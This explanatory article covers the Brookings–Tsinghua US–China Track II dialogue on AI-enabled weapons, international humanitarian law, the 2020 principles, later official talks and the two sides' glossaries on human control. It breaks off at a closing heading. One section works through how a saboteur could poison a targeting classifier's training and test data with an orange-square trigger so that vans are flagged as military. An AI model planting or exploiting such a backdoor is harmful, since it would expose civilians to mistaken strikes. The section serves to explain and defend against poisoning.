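# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on protecting civilians from AI-enabled weapons

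## The dialogue and the rules of war it set out to apply

The US–China Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and National Security is a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on the military and security uses of AI. The talks began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing convene them. Diplomats use "Track II" to mean dialogue among experts and former officials who do not represent their governments, and "Track I" to mean official talks.

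Protecting civilians is one of several concerns in the dialogue, and no published document describes a separate programme on it. It arises in discussions of what AI-enabled weapons may lawfully do. These are weapon systems in which AI performs or supports tasks such as finding, identifying or engaging targets. According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), an account from CISS itself, the project began with rules for such weapons. The experts worked on target identification, compliance with international law, training data and system security. By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, both teams held that AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, above all the principles of distinction and proportionality.

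### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits how armed forces fight. Its central written rules on attacks are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The reference text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military targets. Article 51 spells this out by prohibiting attacks aimed at civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attacks not aimed at a specific military objective.

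Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker expects before firing. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

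Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that keep incidental harm low. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect. Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

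Some states have declared how they interpret these words, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* collects their declarations. Australia counts the safety of its attacking forces as part of the military advantage, and weighs the attack as a whole. Austria judges a commander's decision by the information actually available at the time. Under Austria's interpretation, a commander who trusts a machine's mistaken identification has not necessarily broken the law. Much depends on whether there was good reason to trust the machine.

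China acceded to the Protocol on 14 September 1983. The United States signed it on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it. American military planners reported on the treaty to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 1982 (cited in American Branch of the International Law Association, 2015), and in 1987 President Reagan declined to send it to the Senate. The United States disputes some of the Protocol's wording but accepts distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. China has accepted all three in writing. Because the Protocol binds its parties toward one another, it would not apply as a treaty in a war between China and the United States, and both would have to rely on customary law for these rules. A shared reading of that law therefore has some value even though only China joined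 the treaty.

Proportionality has a separate meaning in the law on when states may use force at all. A state acting in self-defence may use only the force it needs to stop or repel the attack. This test concerns the scale of the whole response, and civilian harm need not be a factor. Suppose a drone from one navy sinks another navy's unmanned patrol boat. If the second navy destroys the first navy's entire fleet at sea in response, it exceeds proportionate self-defence even if no civilian dies. A single missile fired at a fuel store beside a crowded ferry terminal could be a modest response in scale and still break the rule on proportionality in attacks.

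The dialogue's texts use "proportionality" in two senses. The 2024 Brookings commentary pairs it with distinction, so there it means the rule on attacks. Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, reports a shared concern about "proportionality of response to any attack" through AI-enabled platforms, and about keeping human commanders in the loop so that a clash does not escalate. Here proportionality means the rule on self-defence, which a military could fully satisfy without doing anything to protect people living near a target.

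### Why AI strains distinction

A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, can be right 95% of the time and still flag more civilian vehicles than military ones as military. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area in a day and 20 of them are military. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on each kind, it flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles, but it also flags 5% of the 980 civilian vehicles, which is 49. The operator receives 68 flags, and 49 of them, about 72%, are for civilian vehicles.

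The wrong flags result as much from the mix of traffic as from the classifier. If the same classifier saw 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it would produce 475 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, an error rate of only 5% among its flags. A developer who tested it on a balanced set of pictures would therefore see an excellent result but learn little about how it performs in a city. Higher accuracy would help, but even at 99% on each kind of vehicle, a third of the flags in the original example would be wrong. For fewer than one in ten to be wrong, a classifier that caught 19 military vehicles could mislabel at most two of the 980 civilian ones.

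Precautions can catch mistakes between a flag and an attack. If a reviewer checks every flag against a separate source, such as a second sensor or a patrol on the ground, and is also right 95% of the time, about 18 military vehicles and two or three civilian ones remain flagged. A reviewer who glances at the same blurred image for a few seconds will tend to repeat the machine's mistakes. The law sets no permitted error rate, so whether the attacker took enough precautions depends on what they could feasibly have done to verify the target.

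In real conflicts, lawful targets can be hard to identify. The Protocol requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack, but Article 44 allows those who cannot do so to keep combatant status if they carry their arms openly. Other fighters unlawfully disguise themselves as civilians. A delivery truck can become a military objective because it carries ammunition, which a camera cannot see from outside.

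### How the dialogue works

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, talk of an AI arms race was common in Washington and Beijing, and trust between them was low. Meserole and his colleagues worried that two powers building military AI without a channel of communication would misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted. It also seemed better to start with two countries than with the whole world because, as Meserole saw it, useful norms in nuclear non-proliferation had formed between two powers first and then spread.

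The idea for the dialogue arose in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled at the webinar that the Brookings side proposed bilateral talks to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, after a session on AI. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to CISS. The Berggruen Institute, a philanthropy based in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy that the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest founded, paid for the meetings. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, so his favourable account of the talks comes from one of their sponsors.

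Fu led the Chinese side at first, opposite John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, and Zhu Qichao, of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, ran the project under them. Allen left Brookings in 2022. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, spoke at the eighth round in Milan in September 2023 (CISS 2023), and by January 2025 he had headed the US delegation for about two years. No one person has filled that role on the Chinese side since Fu. Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, closed the tenth round with Kahl, Xiao Qian closed the eleventh with him, and the centre's director, Da Wei, spoke beside him at the thirteenth.

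The first ground rule was privacy. Meserole recalled that the teams published nothing for a few years, although CISS dates the first public release of results to December 2020, fourteen months after the opening round. Either way, participants could speak early on without preparing for a public audience. Xiao and Zhu write, however, that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments.

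Before the initial rounds, each team also sent the other memos it had written. Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI fails. He reasoned that if each side believes the other does not understand these failures and is skipping safeguards, each has a reason to skip them too and rush its weapons into service. A memo that describes the failures competently removes that reason, though a team of scholars could hardly prove that its government acts on the knowledge.

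Participants describe the scenario game more fully than any other method. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, began with short hypothetical cases. Once participants could meet in person, she moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the cases so that a reader could not tell which country had suffered the accident. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. The cases have included lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, swarms that mix different types of drone, and large language models that advise commanders. CISS (2024) describes a crisis simulation of this kind at the tenth round, in Bali, where groups looked for ways to manage a crisis and stop it from escalating.

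The games usually focus on escalation. At the webinar, Schneider listed accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation, and the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. None of the games she described centers on an unlawful or excessive strike on civilians. An accident between two militaries can kill civilians, so a safeguard against it may protect them. But a team that asks how to stop a clash from growing is not asking whether the first strike should have happened.

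The teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025. By June 2026 they had held 14, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They met roughly twice a year, with several rounds moved online by the pandemic. The most recent round on public record brought more than 40 participants to Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, according to CISS (2026). The agenda has changed considerably since October 2021, when participants worked through five cases of escalation involving autonomous systems and agreed on the need for safety mechanisms from development through to operation. CISS (2024) reported that the eleventh round, in Venice, covered catastrophic risk and disinformation. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) and its notice of the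 Munich round are mostly about loss of control over AI, misuse by non-state actors and nuclear risk. Neither lists a session on targeting or the law of war.

### "No harm to citizens"

The most direct statement about civilians in connection with the dialogue comes from one of its funders. Opening the 2025 webinar, Forrest summed up the idea behind Minderoo's support with the slogan "no harm to citizens". Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle?* repeats it as the foundation's guiding mantra. Forrest evidently means civilians, since soldiers are citizens too. He rejected the term "collateral damage", called the deliberate destruction of citizens murder, and argued that AI could make it possible for the first time to protect innocent people completely in war.

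The law is less strict than Forrest's slogan. Both the slogan and the Protocol rule out attacks on civilians as such, but the law tolerates incidental harm that is not excessive. A commander who expects a strike on a major ammunition depot to kill two civilians nearby may lawfully go ahead if the military advantage is great enough and no feasible precaution would spare them. The same strike would be wrong under Forrest's slogan. Neither military is likely to adopt a rule of zero harm, because it would prohibit a large share of attacks in towns and reward an enemy who places guns beside apartment blocks.

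Fu Ying's position, which Gardels quotes, is closer to the law. She wanted to limit the damage from AI-enabled strikes to prevent collateral damage, and thought holding such weapons to existing international law was more practical than seeking a total ban. The two teams endorsed distinction and proportionality, not the slogan, which is a donor's aspiration. When Kahl introduced Forrest, he reminded listeners that the speakers' views were their own.

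### Whether unofficial talks are worth having

In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva, Hass asked R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who takes part in the dialogue, why people with no official position should be able to advance talks on matters like these. Hass had heard this doubt both inside and outside government. Edelman agreed that a Track II dialogue makes no policy and cannot claim better access than official talks. He said it is useful for working out ideas that governments can pick up or disown, with full deniability. Officials do not have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each point, he said, so they rely on outsiders who do.

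Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, see promise in US–China talks on the risks of advanced AI but warn that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or unintentionally reveal capabilities. Memos on failure carry a similar risk, because an honest account of how a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier also gives readers a hint about how to fool it. The teams can limit this risk by discussing general kinds of failure rather than particular weapons.

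A separate series of unofficial US–China talks offers some evidence of what such meetings can do. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior US official said that role-played accidents had persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles would not be enough. The official also recalled that, during an argument over acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level, perhaps as a joke. Even if it was a joke, the proposal pointed to a real problem, because two delegations can both endorse the principle of distinction and have very different error rates in mind.

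Edelman's answer explains why governments might want such talks, but it is not evidence that the talks have changed how anyone chooses targets. Most testimony to their value comes from participants. One of them, Xiao Qian, said in 2025 that the experts had built understanding and trust among themselves, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

In 2024, Xiao and Zhu made a narrower case, expecting official talks to take up general AI governance more readily than military AI, leaving weapons to the unofficial Track II talks. The two governments are now moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In the Geneva podcast, Hass named cyber threats and critical infrastructure as the most pressing issues for the formal dialogue. If Xiao and Zhu's forecast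 holds, the rules that protect civilians from AI-enabled weapons depend heavily on Track II, whose last two rounds were largely about other topics.

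## The 2020 principles and how far governments have adopted them

The dialogue first set out its position on those rules in December 2020. By then the two teams had held three one-day meetings, in Beijing, in Munich and online. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), published in the magazine Noema, contains one essay by each author. Only Allen's essay lists what both teams affirmed. He cautioned that the list reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

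### Four questions and three shared points

According to Allen, the teams discussed four questions. The first was whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, including "AI-free zones" where nobody could use them. The second was how countries could avoid unintended escalation by applying proportionality and human oversight to these weapons. The third was whether some data should be off limits for training, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data. The fourth was what part China and the United States should play in building international norms.

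Both teams affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality, and that the weapons' technical limitations mean they should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. The teams also agreed to hold further dialogues.

These points answer the question about proportionality and oversight in general terms, and the promise of more dialogue is a modest answer to the question about norms. The teams affirmed nothing about which targets or data should be off-limits. An AI-free zone would have been the simplest protection for civilians, because a commander could comply by checking a map, without weighing lives against military gain.

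Article 57 of the Additional Protocol places the main duties of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. An engineer who sets a recognition threshold two years before a war does not plan or decide upon an attack, although that choice may determine how many civilian cars the weapon flags. The teams went further than the treaty by including developers. Allen wrote that compliance would require training both the developers and the operators of AI-enabled weapons, and that both should bear responsibility for compliance. He did not explain whether the engineer would answer to a court, an employer or a procurement office.

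Neither writer named precautions as a principle, but the teams wanted more testing and more research into explainable AI, whose outputs people can trace to reasons. Both would help an attacker verify a target. The teams' shared worries included the speed of AI systems, the spread of AI-enabled weapons to non-state groups, and civilian deaths from weapons that make errors or are hijacked.

### How corrupted data could redirect an attack

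Fu and Allen both raised the corruption of training data, but they focused on different harms. Fu feared that another country could contaminate a dataset, producing false reconnaissance that commanders would then use to deploy forces. Allen asked about attacks that fool a system into mistaking civilian targets for military ones, or the reverse.

For example, a developer who wants a program to recognise military trucks collects thousands of pictures, and people label each one "military" or "civilian". Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Because the program learns what makes a truck military only from these labelled pictures, it will rely on whatever features predict the label, whether that is a gun mount or the dirt road where the army happened to park.

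Suppose a saboteur replaces 200 pictures in a collection of 10,000 with pictures of delivery vans. Each van has an orange square on its roof and the label "military". No other picture contains an orange square, so the square predicts the label perfectly, and the program learns to treat it as a sign of a military vehicle. The other 9,800 pictures are sound, so the program still handles ordinary vehicles well. The developer tests it on 1,000 new pictures without orange squares and finds nothing wrong. During a war, the operator may then see any van with an orange square on its roof identified as military with high confidence.

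A cruder saboteur could relabel hundreds of pictures of buses as troop carriers. The program would then misidentify ordinary buses, and a test on correctly labelled pictures would expose the mistakes. But developers often set aside part of the original collection for testing. If the saboteur has relabelled that part too, the program will score well by repeating the errors. Careless labelling can do the same damage.

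Fu proposed rules for collecting, labelling, using and monitoring military data. She wanted developers to gather at least a set amount of data, check that labels were accurate and watch for contamination. Having enough data would not by itself stop the saboteur in the example, who needed to alter only 2% of the pictures. Testing the system on pictures from a separate source would help more, provided some of them showed unusual markings. Keeping a record of every change to the data would also help more.

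An agreement against corrupting data would be harder to design. A military would want an enemy's system to overlook its tanks, so it might resist a total ban. It has less to gain from making the enemy strike buses, so a ban only on corruption that exposes civilians to attack may be more realistic. However, neither side could easily check the other's compliance. To prove tampering, a country would have to reveal something about how its own weapons recognise targets.

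### What each side argued for on its own

Fu preferred relying on existing law to a total ban on weapons that identify and kill people autonomously because she thought global agreement would be hard to reach, negotiations would drag on, and militaries would almost inevitably adopt AI in the meantime. She also called for an inclusive international committee to develop norms at a Tsinghua forum that month, according to Zheng's *China-US relations*.

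Supporters of a ban could reply that a rule against a whole class of weapons is clearer than a rule about how to use them. They could also cite Fu, who wrote that AI-enabled weapons should distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive collateral damage, but that existing AI might not be able to ensure either. If a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, existing law already prohibits sending it to find soldiers in a farming village. Fu and her opponents would then disagree mainly about places with few civilians, such as the open sea, and about weapons that work better than those of 2020.

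The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by autonomy, to clarify the human role at each level and help militaries control the weapons more effectively. Fu gave five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Apart from the lowest, the names resemble those in the scale that carmakers use for self-driving cars.

Fu did not define the levels, and it is hard to guess how a "semi-automated" weapon would differ from a "partially automated" one. A grade would also be a poor measure of the danger to civilians. A fully automated gun that shoots down missiles over an empty ocean threatens few civilians. A program that only recommends targets would get a low grade, but it could contribute to many deaths in a crowded city if officers approve its suggestions without checking them. The grades would be more useful if each came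 with limits on where a military could use the weapon and against what.

Fu made another proposal that has no equivalent in Allen's list. She wrote that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would prohibit all decision aids, since software cannot bear responsibility. She may have meant systems whose designers have ignored responsibility and risk.

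Allen himself argued that governments had a chance in 2020 to agree on limits before most AI-enabled weapons matured. They had begun to debate cybersecurity seriously only after they and others had built a global network and exploited its weaknesses. Once a military has paid for a weapon and written it into its plans, it becomes less willing to give up what the weapon can do.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points to the use of AI tools in the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. If Allen was right, limits are now harder to negotiate than when he wrote. But early rules also have a weakness, because the people who write them must guess what the weapons will look like. Neither essay mentions large language models that advise commanders, which later appeared in the dialogue's scenario games.

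### How much the teams agreed about a single attack

The essays use "proportionality" in both senses. The affirmed point pairs the word with distinction, which suggests that it refers to the rule on civilian harm. Allen's question links it to avoiding escalation. Fu starts from the UN Charter and argues that the intensity and scale of force in self-defence must match the seriousness of the attack or threat.

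Fu also wrote about civilians. She warned about excessive collateral damage and wrote that militaries must limit the scope of damage from AI-enabled strikes. She thought weapons platforms could hardly tell which attacks are "necessary, appropriate and balanced", and wanted to leave room for human commanders' initiative. She also called for a threshold of human involvement to prevent "superfluous injury". That phrase comes from the Additional Protocol's rule against weapons that cause needless suffering, a rule that mainly protects combatants.

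Suppose an AI system finds an ammunition truck parked beside a clinic and predicts that a strike would kill four patients. Judging by the essays, both teams would want an officer to oversee the decision and apply the law. But they did not settle whether the officer may rely on the system's estimate, how accurate such estimates must be, or how much time the officer needs to check them. They also did not consider how to decide whether four deaths would be excessive. Two militaries could agree on standards for estimates and checks without resolving that question.

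The teams agreed that the law applies and that civilian deaths are a shared concern. The essays contain much less evidence that the teams shared a method for judging a particular strike.

### From the essays to the nuclear pledge

Both writers wanted their governments to talk directly. On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue on AI. Brookings suggested in April 2024 that the dialogue cover military AI, including human oversight and compliance with international law. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement.

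The April commentary also added to the 2020 principles. According to Brookings, the two teams now agreed that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House record that Lonergan quotes.

The dialogue plausibly helped the governments reach this position. The experts had reached it first, in similar words, and their institutions reported to government departments. Brookings wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other on such questions.

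But the idea had other sources. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Existing American policy is enough to explain why Biden wanted the pledge. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, where officials had to decide whether to accept an American proposal. Only testimony from the pledge's negotiators could show whether it did.

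The pledge could matter a great deal to civilians, since nuclear weapons can kill so many of them at once. But it only governs who decides to use those weapons, so a leader who personally orders a nuclear strike on a city has kept the pledge even if the strike violates the law of war. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons, where a program is much more likely to be choosing targets, such as trucks and buildings.

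### The declaration neither government signed

Governments had a chance to adopt wider principles in 2026, at the third summit on the responsible use of military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a joint declaration. China and the United States did not sign it.

Despite China's refusal, Li Chijiang, who led its delegation, told the summit that countries should comply with international humanitarian law and keep weapon systems under human control. His statement resembles the 2020 principles, but it came from one government and creates no obligations between China and the United States.

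Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily whose explanations Geopolitechs summarises, argued that Washington wanted to protect its technological lead and its freedom to deploy weapons, while Beijing objected to vague wording and feared rules that would entrench Western dominance. His account is kinder to China, though he accepts that it also wanted room to develop its own weapons. His more persuasive explanation is that military AI is secret, so each government would have trouble checking whether the other was keeping its promises and might suspect it of cheating. That objection is weaker against a promise to obey rules that both governments already accept as law.

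### The official talks of 2026

The two governments took up AI again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would be the first such talks under the Trump administration. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan writes that American officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents.

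Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments then announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions weapons or the law of war.

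Lonergan regards these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. They include no means of enforcement or verification, and she doesn't consider them arms control. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports similarly modest hopes among experts at a Brookings discussion in October. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments begin by sharing limited information about incidents. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control and preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Such talks could easily include distinction and proportionality.

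By November the American agenda was mostly about advanced models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which sounded like a much larger step than exchanging methods.

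AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports remarks in which Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions", and at others that it barred AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions" and required a human to be involved in launching any major operation. The narrower versions would protect civilians much less. Striking one truck with a missile is a military decision but hardly a major operation. If a general approves a bombing campaign, a human has been involved in launching it, even if a program then chooses every target.

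The Chinese accounts are more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. A longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence. Neither account mentions military AI. Xi may have agreed to more in private, but Bessent's remarks are weak evidence of what he agreed to. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

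As of early December 2026, the two governments have publicly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and one of them has announced a broader understanding on military decisions. Neither commitment applies distinction or proportionality to AI-enabled weapons. Human involvement allows these rules to be applied but does not ensure it.

The incident channel may not help much with mistaken strikes either. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent has spoken of warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. That description clearly includes a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a foreign power grid, but less clearly a drone that mistakes a fishing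 boat for a patrol vessel and sinks it.

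## The two glossaries and what they say about human control

The 2020 principles left each side to interpret words such as "oversight" and "control" for itself. At the 2025 Brookings webinar, Kahl said participants realised early in the talks that, without shared definitions of AI terms, they could not be sure what the other side meant. So the American experts wrote one glossary and the Chinese experts wrote another, and neither side had to accept the other's definitions. The purpose, according to Brookings (2024), was for each side to understand precisely what the other meant by its terms.

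Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in September 2023, said at the webinar that the group also wanted to understand why the two sides define things differently. Her example was meaningful human control, the idea that people must make informed decisions about the use of a weapon. She thought each side's technological traditions, security culture and view of risk shaped its understanding of the term.

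Both glossaries are dated 30 August 2024 and have 26 entries, in the same order and under the same five headings. The American team drew on government publications where it could, but Brookings stresses that none of the definitions is official. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 compilers. Two worked at the military's National University of Defense Technology, two were retired senior colonels from the National Defense University, and one, Li Qiang, directed a university institute of military law. The American glossary credits its experts only as a group.

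At the Munich round in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definitions appeared on 15 March and the Chinese ones a week later. On 20 January 2026, the Americans added one more term and CISS released its own entry on "loss of control", according to its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

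### One munition under two definitions

The American definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The Chinese team relied on China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the government submitted to UN talks on conventional weapons. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable system.

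Suppose an operator launches a small explosive drone to search a ten-kilometre square for army trucks. The drone compares what its camera records with stored patterns, picks a truck and dives on it without human approval. The operator can recall it by radio until the dive, and its software does not change in flight. Under the American definition this munition is autonomous even though the operator can recall it, but the Chinese criteria give a different result.

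| Chinese mark | Meaning | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough payload to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Arguably not, since the operator can recall it |
| No means of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, setting or target | No, it looks for army trucks |
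| Self-evolution | It learns and extends its abilities beyond human expectations | No |

The paper says that the characteristics of an unacceptable system "should include but not limited to" these five, which leaves it unclear how many a weapon needs. But it then proposes a treaty, modelled on the protocol against blinding laser weapons, to ban systems with all five. If a weapon needs all five, the munition falls outside the ban. It would still lack the last two even if the enemy jammed the radio and nobody could recall it. A rule that required only one characteristic would make no sense, because every rifle is lethal and would therefore count as unacceptable.

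A ban on weapons with all five marks would prohibit very little, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target already violates the rule of distinction, and few commanders would want a weapon they cannot stop. *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the marks to 2018, when China proposed them as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general, and calls that definition "somewhat narrow". China argues for a narrow ban because a general one could damage legitimate defence, and because autonomy in one step of an attack does not necessarily cause indiscriminate harm. This argument is good for a drone that only navigates by itself but weaker for a munition that chooses what to hit.

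The munition is not necessarily "acceptable" either. Acceptable systems must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The recall button may meet the second requirement, but if the munition regularly mistakes delivery vans for army trucks, it fails on distinction and belongs in neither category. China favours "tiered and categorized" regulation of acceptable systems, an idea close to the five grades of autonomy that Fu Ying suggested in 2020, but it would let each country choose its own measures.

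The American category is wider, but weapons that fall into it are subject to review rather than prohibited. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems, such as those that defend a ship against incoming missiles, but a munition that finds and attacks trucks across open country would not be exempt. Its designers would also have to ensure that it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else breaks off or asks the operator for further input.

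An American official who talks about fielding autonomous weapons could therefore mean something like this munition, while a Chinese listener with the 2018 definition in mind would picture a machine that nobody can stop.

### What the operator must know, and when

The American entry on meaningful human control comes from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It has three components:

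- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

The Chinese entry is mainly about timing. People confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it locks on and before it strikes, so that the attack does not depend entirely on the judgment of sensors or software. In the Chinese-language original, people make the "final" confirmation at these points, a word missing from the English version. Although the project is meant to make meanings precise, the heading of the original is also closer to "purposeful" than to "meaningful" human control.

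The American entry does not specify when the operator must decide, so one informed decision at launch might be enough if the operator knows from a recent patrol that only enemy convoys are using the roads in the search area. It would not be enough under the Chinese entry, because nobody confirms the truck as a target before the munition dives. A recall button does not replace that confirmation, because if the operator is distracted, a weapon with only a recall button will attack rather than wait for confirmation.

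So the munition falls outside the Chinese ban but lacks meaningful human control as the Chinese experts define it. The two positions are compatible because China requires only "human control" of acceptable systems. The Chinese glossary defines human control separately, under "controllability", as people's ability to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate what an AI system does. A working recall button largely meets that standard.

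The Chinese entry is weak because it does not specify what the person confirming a target must know. Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, cite reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target generated by an AI system called Lavender. An officer could satisfy the Chinese wording by looking at a target three times for 20 seconds, without finding out whether the man on the screen was a fighter or the fighter's brother. The American entry is stricter because it requires the officer to know enough to ensure that the strike is lawful.

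A definition that combined the two would require a well-informed person to confirm each target just before the strike, and it would protect civilians better than either one alone. Both militaries would find it hard to accept, because it would prohibit the truck-hunting munition altogether and because a ship's crew facing 30 incoming missiles could not confirm each one in time. An exception for missile defence would solve much of that problem, since such systems seldom aim at anything a civilian might be inside.

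Neither entry is official policy. The Chinese compilers say that meaningful human control is a concept from scholars' papers, not an official military term. The American directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the American glossary quotes in another entry. CNAS (2023) called this phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations and noted that the Pentagon kept it unchanged when it revised the directive in 2023.

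In another report, Tsinghua CISS says that the United States and four allies submitted a joint paper in June 2021 arguing that human judgment was essential to the lawful use of these weapons. The report also says that developed countries gradually accepted talk of "human control" as campaigners and some developing countries pressed for a ban. The Chinese government uses "human control" too, but without the word "meaningful". In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the same UN forum, China asks that military AI comply with international humanitarian law and minimize collateral casualties, and does not mention meaningful human control.

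### Who checks that a target is lawful

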